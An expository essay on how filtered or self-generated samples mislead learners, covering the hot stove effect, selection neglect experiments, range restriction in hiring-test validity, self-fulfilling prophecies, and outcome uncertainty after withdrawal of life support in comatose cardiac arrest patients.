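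A two-period case shows how most learners can think their option is below average even though the average belief is accurate. Suppose the true values of options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each outcome varies around its option's true value by the same amount. The learner knows this, and tries an option again only if the first outcome was positive. Half of all learners get a negative first outcome, so they form a negative belief and keep it. Of the other half, one in six changes to a negative belief after the second outcome. As a result, 58 percent think their option is below average, although they know that only half of all options are. The average belief is still exactly 0, because the learners who remain positive have more evidence and so hold more extreme beliefs. In Denrell's simulations, learners saw two outcomes and then either ten more or one more. Among Bayesian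 learners, 53 percent ended up thinking their option was below average when outcomes were fairly consistent, and 58 percent did when outcomes were noisier.

Le Mens and Denrell proved in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) that systematic errors can arise even when people know exactly how their sample came about and process it perfectly, as long as they choose options partly for the results and not purely to learn. Explanations of such errors usually assume that people don't realize their sample is skewed. The proof implies that warning a manager about the hot stove effect is not enough to prevent it. The manager could regard a bad impression of a university as tentative and still have no good reason to hire there again.

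### When avoidance is the right decision

Suppose a firm knows that 60 percent of the graduates it hires from university A succeed. University B is new to the firm and is equally likely to be a strong source, where 80 percent succeed, or a weak one, where 40 percent do. The firm hires one graduate from B, who fails. Graduates from a weak source fail three times as often as those from a strong one, so the chance that B is strong falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4. The next graduate from B has a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent for one from A.

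If the firm expects to hire only five more people, its best policy is to drop B. Its belief about B is also reasonable given what it has seen. But a quarter of the universities that firms drop in this way are strong, and the firms never find out which. By contrast, a weak university whose first hire happens to succeed soon loses its good reputation, because the firm keeps hiring there and sees the failures.

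The same reasoning applies to risk. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell showed that a learner who is indifferent to risk can learn to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff and a symmetric spread of outcomes, even while following the best possible learning policy. An observer might wrongly conclude that this learner dislikes risk or is prejudiced against the gamble.

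### Impressions of people

People usually spend more time with those they like. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell argued that bad first impressions are therefore more stable than good ones. Someone who seems rude at a first meeting may not get a second meeting in which to make a better impression.

A bad impression is more likely to last if you can avoid the other person. Imagine two equally likable colleagues, one who shares your office and one who works on another floor. You will see your office mate again however the first day goes. With the numbers from the two-period case, your impression of your office mate averages 0 and has a 50 percent chance of being negative, while your impression of the other colleague averages −0.20 and has a 62.5 percent chance of being negative.

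Denrell proposed that this explains why people tend to think better of those who live or work near them and worse of members of other groups, whom they meet less often and can more easily avoid. The same process could also produce systematic differences in performance evaluations. If a manager stops giving projects to an employee who did badly on the first one, the evaluation will rest on that project. Prejudice may still contribute to any of these patterns, so finding one doesn't show what caused it. A better test is to give people the feedback that avoidance would have hidden and see whether their judgments change.

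### Showing people what they passed up

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook had students play a computer game called BeanFest. The students saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles, and decided whether to eat each one. Eating a bean gained or lost them 10 points, and they saw its effect only if they ate it. After three rounds with the same 36 beans, they classified beans as good or bad. In the first experiment, they correctly identified 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones.

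The second experiment tested whether the gap between good and bad beans arose because people pay more attention to bad outcomes. It showed some students what each rejected bean would have done. The gap vanished for these students but remained large for the rest. If attention were the cause, both groups should have shown the gap. Overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups, so the extra feedback mainly changed the kind of mistake people made. Both groups were still too quick to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, even those that resembled good and bad beans equally.

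The gap doesn't depend on human emotion either. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, trained a small neural network on a similar task. It learned to tell good items from bad ones perfectly when it got feedback after every trial, but not when it got feedback only after approaching an item.

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning found a similar pattern for trust. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, whether or not they were paid for accuracy. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted.

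Feedback about rejected options doesn't always change behavior. *Recency records and recaps* describes an experiment in which buyers bid for objects of unknown value. Telling buyers what an object was worth, even when their bid had been rejected, had very little effect. This suggests that mistaken beliefs about the objects they failed to buy were not their main problem. The most recent events strongly influenced them.

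Showing learners what the option they rejected would have given them can make their decisions worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) had 78 students choose repeatedly between two buttons. The short-term button always gave 20 points more than the long-term one, but each press of the long-term button raised the points available from both over the next ten trials. Someone who always pressed the long-term button would soon earn 80 points a trial, while someone who always pressed the short-term one would earn 30. Students who saw only the points they earned pressed the long-term button 49 percent of the time. Those who also saw what the other button would have given pressed it 21 percent of the time, and 19 percent of this group tried it once and never returned to it.

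The forgone payoffs in that experiment accurately showed what a different choice would have earned on that trial, but the students needed to know what a different habit would have earned over many trials. In BeanFest, a bean's effect didn't depend on what the student had eaten before, so a student could learn all there was to know about a rejected bean by seeing its outcome once.

### Hot stove or small samples

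If people always saw the payoffs of the options they didn't choose, the hot stove effect would disappear, and Denrell's 2007 model implies that they would take more risks. Researchers dispute how much of the caution seen in experiments comes from this effect, because people also rely on small samples of their past experience. Someone who recalls only a few outcomes will often recall none of the rare ones, and so will give them too little weight.

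Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested a choice in which relying on small samples should favor one option and the hot stove effect should favor the other. One button paid 4 points with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The other always paid 3. People who recall only two outcomes of the risky button will recall no zeros 64 percent of the time, so relying on small samples should make it look attractive. The hot stove effect should drive people away from it after a zero. In earlier experiments by Barron and Erev, people chose the risky button in 63 percent of 400 trials, which suggested that small samples mattered more. When Fujikawa repeated the task with 42 students in Kyoto, they chose it 48 percent of the time. Fujikawa concluded that the two effects roughly cancel out and are equally important.

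Individuals varied greatly around these averages. In Fujikawa's data, three students chose the risky button exactly once in 400 trials, which is what the hot stove effect would produce if that one try had paid nothing. Two others never chose it, so a bad experience with it cannot explain their caution. Because of this variation, a 95 percent confidence interval for the Kyoto average runs from about 38 to 58 percent. The earlier figure is also uncertain, so the difference between the two studies is weak evidence about how the two tendencies compare.

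Whether the hot stove effect should favor the safe button here is also less clear than Fujikawa assumes. Denrell's 2007 model implies that learners can become risk-seeking when an option usually pays well and occasionally pays very badly, as the risky button does, because most of them start with a good outcome. In another of Fujikawa's problems, students chose between a sure 3 points and a button that paid 32 points with a probability of 0.1 and nothing otherwise. They chose the risky button only 22 percent of the time, but both tendencies predict caution in that problem, so the result can't separate them.

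Comparisons between partial and full feedback are more informative, because showing people their forgone payoffs removes the hot stove effect but not their reliance on small samples. Fujikawa notes that the clearest evidence of people underweighting rare bad outcomes comes from studies with full feedback. When people see only their own payoffs, they still underweight rare good outcomes, but there is no clear sign that they underweight rare bad ones. The hot stove effect and reliance on small samples would together produce this pattern. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017), which analyzed a wide range of learning experiments, also found that people respond differently to rare bad outcomes under the two kinds of feedback. Plonsky and Erev attribute the difference partly to the hot stove effect and partly to people's search for patterns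 and their tendency to change course after a surprise. The hot stove effect probably does cause caution in these tasks, but nobody has established how much each cause contributes.

### What exploration costs

The direct way to correct a false bad impression is to try the option again, which means accepting some bad results. In a later BeanFest experiment, Fazio and colleagues encouraged some students to be adventurous and others to be careful. The adventurous students had a smaller gap between how well they learned the good beans and how well they learned the bad ones. But they ate 76 percent of the good beans and 61 percent of the bad ones, compared with 67 and 46 percent for the careful students. Over 100 beans of each kind, those rates would earn the adventurous students 150 points and the careful ones 210.

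Students in that game could use what they learned for only three rounds. Exploration is more valuable when many choices lie ahead. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, after its one bad hire from university B, tries five more graduates from there and switches to B if at least four succeed. Each trial hire is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than a hire from A, so the firm loses half a successful hire on average during the trial. A strong university would pass the test 74 percent of the time and a weak one 9 percent. Allowing for the chance of switching by mistake, the trial raises the success rate of later hires by an average of about 2.4 percentage points. The firm needs about 21 later hires to make up that loss, which would take seven years at three hires a year but only weeks at 200 a year.

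The firm could lower the cost by stopping the trial as soon as the results looked hopeless. It might also ask other employers how their hires from B had done, and so learn something without risking more of its own positions.

Another approach is to react more slowly to bad results. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise learning protects against giving up on good options too early, but makes people persist longer with bad ones. If the firm drops a university whenever the first hire from it fails, it will drop 20 percent of strong universities and 60 percent of weak ones. If it drops a university only when the first two hires both fail, it will drop only 4 percent of the strong ones, but also only 36 percent of the weak ones.

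## Learning from a filtered sample

A manager who stops recruiting from a university after one bad hire limits their own evidence about its graduates. Often, though, cases drop out before the learner can observe them. Weak firms close, strong candidates turn down offers, and admissions committees reject most applicants. The remaining cases can show a pattern that didn't hold in the full set.

### Survivors and ceilings

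Survivorship hides failures from learners. Suppose two business plans both earn an average profit of zero. Profits have a standard deviation of $1 million under the cautious plan and $2 million under the bold one, and any firm that loses more than $1 million closes. If profits follow a normal distribution, 16 percent of the cautious firms and 31 percent of the bold ones close. The cautious survivors average a profit of about $0.29 million and the bold survivors about $1.02 million. Someone who studies only the surviving firms will conclude that the bold plan is more profitable, although it has the same average profit as the cautious plan and more risk.

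Censorship, in the statistical sense, means that a case is recorded but part of its outcome is cut off. Say five clerks could process 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 claims a day, but the office gives nobody more than 45. The records will show 30, 40, 45, 45 and 45. The manager sees an average of 41 instead of 50 and no difference between the three best clerks. Even an entry test that had ranked all five perfectly would look useless to the manager for distinguishing those three. Nobody will discover the spare capacity until someone gives a clerk more work than the records suggest the clerk can handle.

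### How a narrower range weakens a correlation

Range restriction occurs when the people in a sample vary less than the people the learner wants to know about. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores are close together, so the scores can account for little of the difference in their work, while health, motivation and luck still vary about as much as they did among the applicants.

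Karl Pearson published a formula for the effect in 1903. Let ρ be the test's validity among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among the people hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. When the firm selects on the test itself, the correlation among the people hired is

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ²(1 − u²)).

Suppose a firm hires the top 20 percent of scorers on a test with a validity of 0.50. If scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation among those hired is 0.468 times that among all applicants, so u² is 0.219. The numerator is 0.50 × 0.468 = 0.234 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.25 × 0.781) = 0.897, which gives a correlation of 0.26 among those hired. The test accounts for 25 percent of the variation in performance among applicants but only 7 percent among those hired.

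The test is as good as it was. A score ten points higher still goes with the same expected increase in performance, and hiring on the test still raises the hit rate. But a firm that checks its test against the performance of 50 employees may well find no statistically significant correlation. If the observed correlation were 0.26, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.50, which includes zero. The firm might then drop a good test. Another firm might keep a worthless interview because strong applicants give it a high hit rate.

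A sample can lose scores at both ends of the range. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, a commentary on hiring research, points out that firms dismiss poor performers during probation, promote excellent ones out of the job, and lose top candidates who reject their offers. The simple formula does not account for any of these losses.

### Merits that look opposed

Most institutions judge candidates on several merits and let strength in one make up for weakness in another. Suppose a graduate department rates test scores and letters of recommendation from 1 to 3, finds all nine combinations equally common, and admits anyone whose two ratings add up to at least 5. Every admitted student with a middling test score then has excellent letters, but only half of those with top test scores do. Among admitted students, higher test scores therefore tend to go with weaker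 letters, even though the two ratings were unrelated among applicants.

If ratings follow a normal distribution and the department admits the top 20 percent on the sum, two merits that are unrelated among applicants correlate at −0.64 among the students admitted. Even merits that correlate at +0.30 among applicants would correlate at −0.42 among students. A professor who knows only the students could easily conclude, for instance, that people who test well lack the qualities that impress a teacher.

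In 1975, the psychologist Robyn Dawes used this reasoning to explain why graduate admissions measures predicted so little about how admitted students later did. Suppose test scores and recommendation letters are unrelated, and each correlates 0.40 with later success among applicants. If a department selected on test scores alone, the correlation between scores and success among admitted students would be 0.20. If it selected on the sum of the two measures, the correlation would be 0.13, because admitted students with lower scores would tend to have stronger letters, which also go with success.

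Among admitted students, a test with no predictive value would seem to predict worse performance. If letters had a validity of 0.50 and the test had none, scores would correlate at −0.26 with success in this group, because high scorers could get in with weaker letters. So when a department lets high scores make up for weaker letters, even a small positive correlation among its students is better evidence for the test than it appears to be.

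### The dispute over correcting for the filter

An employer that knows how widely its applicants' scores varied can reverse Pearson's formula to estimate a test's validity from the people it hired. Researchers who pool many studies in a meta-analysis seldom have that information for every study. Since 2022, personnel psychologists have argued over how to handle the missing information, because the answer changes which hiring methods look best.

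The standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, in which work sample tests, general mental ability tests and structured interviews all had validities above 0.50. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many such figures were too high because earlier researchers had corrected too much.

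Their argument depends on how studies recruit people. A predictive study tests applicants and later measures the performance of those hired. A concurrent study tests people who already work for the firm. Normally only a predictive study shows how much hiring narrowed the range of scores, so researchers took their correction from predictive studies and applied it to every study. But about 80 percent of the studies were concurrent, and firms had usually hired the employees in them using something other than the test, such as an interview.

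Choosing people by interview narrows the spread of their test scores only to the extent that interview and test scores are correlated. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations much above 0.50 between different kinds of hiring method. At a correlation of 0.50, hiring the top 20 percent by interview leaves test scores with about 90 percent of their original standard deviation, compared with 47 percent when hiring by test score.

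Using the wrong correction can therefore inflate an estimate. Suppose a concurrent study finds a correlation of 0.25 in a firm whose hiring barely narrowed the range of scores. A researcher corrects it with a figure from predictive studies in which firms hired the top half of scorers, leaving 60 percent of the scores' original standard deviation. The correction raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.40.

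Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Some of the changes come from newer data rather than the treatment of range restriction.

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
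| Life-history questionnaires scored on past data | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centers | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The 2023 article also lists later updates of 0.23 for ability tests and 0.33 for assessment centers. If an employer hires a fifth of its applicants, and half of all applicants would succeed, the three successive estimates for ability tests imply that about 79, 67 and 63 percent of those hired would succeed.

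Validity varies a good deal between workplaces. Structured interviews have the highest average, but their validity would fall below 0.18 in roughly one setting in ten. For the life-history questionnaires, the equivalent threshold is 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer them. Employers who combine methods also lose less validity than the table suggests. Across all possible combinations of five common methods, average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

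Critics objected to both the method and the ranking. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the case against correcting concurrent studies. Sackett's team answered that they favor correcting whenever the necessary information exists, but that it doesn't exist for most studies in a meta-analysis. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defended ability tests with evidence on other measures of success at work. Others complained that the new figure for ability tests didn't account for how complex the jobs were.

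In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) found another reason earlier estimates for ability tests were too high. Researchers had used national norms when they should have used the spread of scores among recent local applicants. People who apply for the same job tend to be more alike than people in the whole population, so using national norms makes an employer's filter look stricter than it was.

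Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, called the 2022 ranking "flawed and misleading". If researchers correct only some estimates, a gap between two methods may reflect only how much each method's samples had narrowed. Sackett's team replied in August 2025 that "conservative estimation" means only leaving a figure uncorrected when there is no sound basis for a correction, and that most of the objections concern other choices.

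The critics have a point, because a filter that barely narrows test scores can still weaken their correlation with performance. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.50 and correlates at 0.50 with the interview a firm used to hire the top 20 percent of applicants. If the interview predicts performance only through what it shares with the test, the test's correlation with performance among employees is 0.46. If the interview itself has a validity of 0.50, the correlation is 0.38, even though the spread of test scores is the same in both cases. Leaving concurrent studies uncorrected therefore does little harm where the earlier hiring method predicted performance poorly and more where it predicted performance well, but studies seldom report how well it did.

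Applying one large correction to every study is hard to defend, so the 1998 figures are probably too high, though it is less certain by how much. Some practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they were relieved to see the lower estimates because they had never been able to match the old ones in their own firms. This is weak support for the lower estimates, since a firm that checks a test on its own employees is also using a filtered sample.

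### Whether people allow for the filter

Psychometricians at least know that the filter exists. Selection neglect is the error of treating a filtered sample as representative. Economists have measured how common this error is in tasks where they control what people see.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked students in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that fell on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

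In one task, a participant who first saw 150 and guessed high then saw 110, 130 and 70. These four numbers average 115. But the two hidden numbers had to be low, and low numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was (150 + 110 + 130 + 70 + 70 + 70)/6 = 100. The median answer was 100 in a control group that saw a 70 on the screen for each hidden number, and 110 among participants who had to infer the hidden values themselves.

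Enke scored each answer from 0 (fully corrected for the hidden numbers) to 1 (averaged only the visible numbers). The filter raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6. Among participants who used a consistent method, 87 percent either corrected exactly or ignored the hidden numbers completely. About a third of all participants were close to the right method.

One group did six practice tasks and learned the true average after each, but Enke found no sign that this made them neglect the hidden numbers any less. A wrong answer has many possible causes when the numbers are random, and nothing in the feedback drew their attention to the numbers they had not seen.

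In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) gave people much longer to learn. In each of 100 rounds, students at New York University voted for either a safe project with a known payoff or a risky one that paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. Two computers also voted, and the majority decided. Students learned whether the risky project was good only if the majority chose it. It had a 25 percent chance of being good, but the students were not told this.

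For 66 of the students, the computers had some expertise, always voting for a good risky project and voting for a bad one a third of the time. If a student votes for the risky project half the time, all the good projects go ahead but only a third of the bad ones do, so half of the risky projects the student sees are good. The student's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the project is bad, so the best policy is never to vote for the risky project.

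Almost nobody found this policy. The risky projects that these students saw were good 56 percent of the time, and the students' average estimate was 48 percent. For the rounds in which their own vote had decided the outcome, they estimated 45 percent, but the correct answer was zero. Among students who had settled on a strategy, those facing expert computers recommended the risky project up to an average safe payoff of 2.42, compared with 2.03 for those whose computers voted at random.

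The students made a partial correction, seemingly without understanding why. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median student gave rounds in which their own vote was decisive about three times as much weight as other rounds. This helped only a little, because such rounds were a minority. For someone indifferent to risk, even giving them eight times as much weight would only have lowered the threshold to the level that was right with random computers.

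### Learning from other people's successes

Someone considering a career can ask only the people who chose it. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) built this problem into an investment game with 192 participants in Berlin. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40. Each participant saw one die and a record of past projects in which two other people had invested after seeing one of the other dice.

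A participant who sees a 6 has a 15 percent chance of success, too low to justify the cost. But if the others invest only when their own die shows 6 or more, 30 percent of the recorded projects in which that participant's die shows 6 will have succeeded, just enough to make investing look worthwhile. Someone who calculates correctly and is indifferent to risk invests only on a 9 or 10, which comes up 20 percent of the time.

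In the last five rounds, participants who saw the outcomes of all projects invested 28 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who saw only the outcomes of projects that others had chosen. Barron and colleagues then replaced one of the three players with a computer that knew all three dice and invested only in projects that would succeed. The human players invested even more often, at 42 percent, because a better-informed colleague chooses fewer failing projects and so leaves fewer failures for others to see. The excess investment almost disappeared when all the players saw the same die, because the others had then filtered projects only on information that the participant also had, so the observed success rate for each number was accurate.

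In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues separated mistaken beliefs from a taste for risk by comparing each person's investments with that person's choices between lotteries with known odds. One set of lotteries had the true odds, and the other had the odds that the filtered record suggested. Of 202 participants in the main version, 47 percent invested exactly as they did at the misleading odds, and another 25 percent invested even more. Only 3 percent invested as they did at the true odds.

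### What helped people correct

Most of Enke's participants could do the arithmetic. When he asked for the average of numbers drawn only from above or below 100, almost 80 percent got it right. But many did not realize that the hidden numbers mattered. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the median neglect score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. Making the visible numbers simpler also helped, apparently because people could then pay more attention to the hidden ones.

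Prompts did not help Barron and colleagues' investors, whether they were leading questions that encouraged thinking about the record or an extra table showing how many projects earlier investors had taken on. Using two dice instead of three reduced the error, but most of it remained. The results probably differ from Enke's because of what people had to do after noticing the filter. In Enke's task they only had to fill in a 70 or a 130, whereas the investors had to work out a probability from several unseen dice.

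*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports the clearest case of people learning correctly from a filtered sample. Participants guessed whether 10, 40 or 60 percent of the balls in an urn were red. A computer drew five balls in each of ten periods and showed every red ball, but each blue ball only a tenth of the time. From an urn with 40 percent red balls, it would show about 20 red and 3 blue over the ten periods, so the visible sample would be 87 percent red.

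Participants who knew the exact rule guessed 60 percent in 31 percent of cases, close to the true frequency of one in three. That share was 53 percent among those who knew only that some draws were hidden, and 57 percent among those told nothing about hidden draws. Each version ran in a single session of 62 students, so differences between sessions could explain part of the gap. Even so, the warning alone was much less effective than the exact rule.

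More reflective participants did no better without the rule. They more consistently took the visible sample at face value, so they were more likely to overestimate the share of red balls. Confidence was about the same in all three groups and rose in each over the ten periods, even though many participants saw samples that were almost entirely red and knew that no urn was more than 60 percent red.

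An employer is usually in the same position as the participants who got only the warning. It knows that it rejected people, but its hiring decisions mix test scores with impressions that nobody wrote down, so it cannot state the rule it used to select its workforce. If it kept every applicant's scores and a note of the reason for each decision, it would have much of the information that the better-informed participants had.

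## Predictions that help cause the outcome they predict

Recording every case protects a learner against a filtered sample, but not against a forecast that changes the outcome. When a prediction is self-fulfilling, people act on it in ways that bring the outcome closer to the forecast, and the forecaster then takes the result as proof of good judgment. The typhoid physician, who infected his own patients, is an extreme case.

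### The run on the bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named this phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells the invented story of the Last National Bank, a sound business in 1932 until a rumor spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings, the queues alarmed other depositors, and the bank failed within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but prompts behavior that makes it true. People who had spread the rumor could then cite the bank's failure as proof that they had been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

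A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. Suppose this one has enough cash to repay 30 percent of its deposits on short notice. It can carry on if customers holding 10 percent of the deposits believe the rumor and withdraw their money, but it runs out of cash if customers holding 40 percent do. A depositor who expects the others to panic is therefore right to hurry, and will feel that the bank's failure justified the decision. Nobody sees that the bank would have survived if the customers had stayed at home.

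Merton used the story to explain racial discrimination. White trade unionists said they kept Black workers out of their unions because Black workers broke strikes. But after the First World War, exclusion from unions and many jobs left thousands of Black workers with few job offers except from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton's evidence was that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. This shows what happened when people stopped acting on the belief, although those industries may have differed in other ways. Merton doubted that education campaigns alone would stop people from acting on the belief.

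### The waiter's tips

Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Suppose every customer would leave $10 after ordinary service and $15 after good service. On a night with 40 diners, he picks out 20 as generous and gives them good service. They leave $15 each and the others leave $10, so all 40 of his forecasts come true, although his judgment has no validity.

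Real tips would vary more, but if they varied randomly around those averages with a standard deviation of $3, his forecasts would still correlate at 0.64 with them. No hiring method in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary predicted job performance that well.

More nights would not help him, because his service always follows his forecast. To find out whether he can judge customers, he would have to give ordinary service to some of those he expects to be generous and good service to some of those he expects to be stingy. The average tips would then be:

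| | Good service | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to be generous | $15 | $10 |
| Expected to be stingy | $15 | $10 |

His normal routine fills only the top left and bottom right cells. He would learn from the other two that the tip depends on the service, not the customer.

The waiter may still have good reason not to try this experiment. Suppose good service takes effort he values at $3 a diner, and he believes generous customers reward it while stingy ones leave $10 regardless. If he is wrong, he could come out $2 ahead on each of the 20 diners he neglects, or $40 a night. If he is right, swapping the service of five diners from each group for one night will cost him $25 in tips. If one night would settle the question and he is 90 percent sure of his judgment, the expected cost is $22.50 and the expected gain is $4 for every later night, so the experiment pays for itself within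 six nights. If he is 99 percent sure, it takes 62 nights.

Every night of apparent success makes the waiter surer that he can read diners, so he sees less reason to run the test. If he only has time to serve 20 people well, the test is also worth nothing financially, because he would earn exactly as much if he knew that all diners were alike. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this dilemma would necessarily choose to learn.

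### How large the effect is in classrooms

The bank and the waiter are thought experiments, so they can't show how strong the effect of a self-fulfilling prediction usually is. Researchers have measured that effect most often in schools. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment at a California elementary school, where they told teachers that a test had identified certain pupils as likely to make rapid progress. They had chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Over the year, the named pupils gained about 12 IQ points on average and the others about 8.

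Because the pupils were chosen at random, the teachers' expectations were the only systematic difference between the groups. The named pupils gained about 15 points more than their classmates in first grade and about 10 more in second grade, but there was little or no difference in the four higher grades. Only about 20 of the named pupils were in the first two grades.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 of them and found that the effect depended on how well teachers already knew their pupils. It was close to zero when teachers had taught the pupils for more than about two weeks before hearing the false information, presumably because they had already formed their own opinions.

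Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed more than three decades of this research in 2005 and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are typically small, with standardized effects of about 0.1 to 0.2. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a teacher who expects one standard deviation more of a pupil would raise the pupil's score by about 1.5 to 3 points. They found that the effects were more likely to fade than to accumulate, so a gain of 2 points a year would probably not add up to 12 over six years of school. They also found signs that the effects may be much stronger for pupils from stigmatized groups.

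Some researchers have argued that teachers' expectations predict achievement mainly because they are accurate. Suppose expectations correlate at 0.60 with later grades, but the standardized effect falls to 0.15 once researchers allow for pupils' earlier achievement and motivation. Then the expectations caused at most a quarter of the correlation, and the rest comes from what teachers correctly noticed. Their effect could be even smaller, because teachers may also notice promising signs that the researchers didn't measure.

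A prediction is most likely to fulfill itself when the action that follows decides the outcome and stops new evidence from arriving. The waiter in the example controlled the only thing that affected the tip. A teacher has less influence, because pupils also have parents and other teachers, and their work gives the teacher fresh evidence every week.

### When a prognosis ends treatment

Doctors face this situation with patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe the case of Hans, aged 62. Doctors restart his heart, but tests suggest severe brain damage, and they expect that he will never regain a tolerable quality of life. They and his family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may be reasonable, but nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

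Suppose 100 patients show a sign that doctors consider hopeless, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, all will die and the sign will appear to be always right. If doctors continue treating 20 chosen at random, about 2 will recover. The records will then show about 98 poor outcomes, although there would have been only 90 if all 100 patients had stayed in treatment.

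Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They studied 2,391 patients treated at a Pittsburgh center between 2010 and 2022 who were unresponsive after doctors had restarted their hearts. About 26 percent regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, and 14 percent became brain-dead or left without regaining consciousness. The researchers classed the outcomes of the other 60 percent, 1,431 patients, as uncertain. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers counted their outcomes as uncertain because doctors might have limited their treatment too. The rate of good outcomes could have been anywhere from 26 percent, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered,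 to 86 percent, if all of them could have, and that range is too wide to be of much use.

To narrow it, the researchers asked 38 specialists from several countries to review the cases, with three or four usually reviewing each case. Each specialist estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital if treatment had continued.

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All experts thought so |
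|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or more | 64 percent of cases | 16 percent of cases |
| 5 percent or more | 31 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent or more | 14 percent | 1 percent |

The 64 percent figure uses a low threshold, because it includes any case in which even one expert saw at least a 1 percent chance. All the experts saw a chance of 10 percent or more in only 18 of the 1,431 cases. But they disagreed about whether the chance reached 1 percent in almost half of the cases, so a patient's prognosis could depend on which doctor was on duty.

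The experts can't settle how many patients would have recovered, because they knew that these patients had died and had gained their expertise on wards where doctors withdraw treatment and never see what would have happened if they had continued it. When the researchers mixed in 30 survivors and concealed their outcomes, the experts did recognize them as recoverable, with a median estimate of a better than even chance of recovery. But that doesn't show how accurate the experts are about patients who look much worse.

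The timing of withdrawals is another concern. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis in Pittsburgh came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took at least 91 hours to wake. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* reports that 9.4 percent of patients who were still in a coma at 72 hours eventually recovered, and cites rates of 12 and about 7 percent from other hospitals. In *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management*, a third of the patients who did well were late awakeners. During the first 48 hours, doctors could not distinguish them from patients with irreversible brain damage by clinical examination.

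*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate.

### What happens when treatment continues

The most direct check is to follow patients whose treatment continued. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and who had no withdrawal of life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, which ranged from having no symptoms to needing some help but still being able to walk.

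Some warning signs were unreliable early on. Doctors tested the pupil and corneal reflexes of 29 of these 33 patients during the first week, and 5 had no reflexes on either side. If doctors had treated absent reflexes as decisive, those 5 patients would probably have died, and their deaths would have counted as correct predictions. By the end of the second week, only 1 of the 33 still lacked these reflexes.

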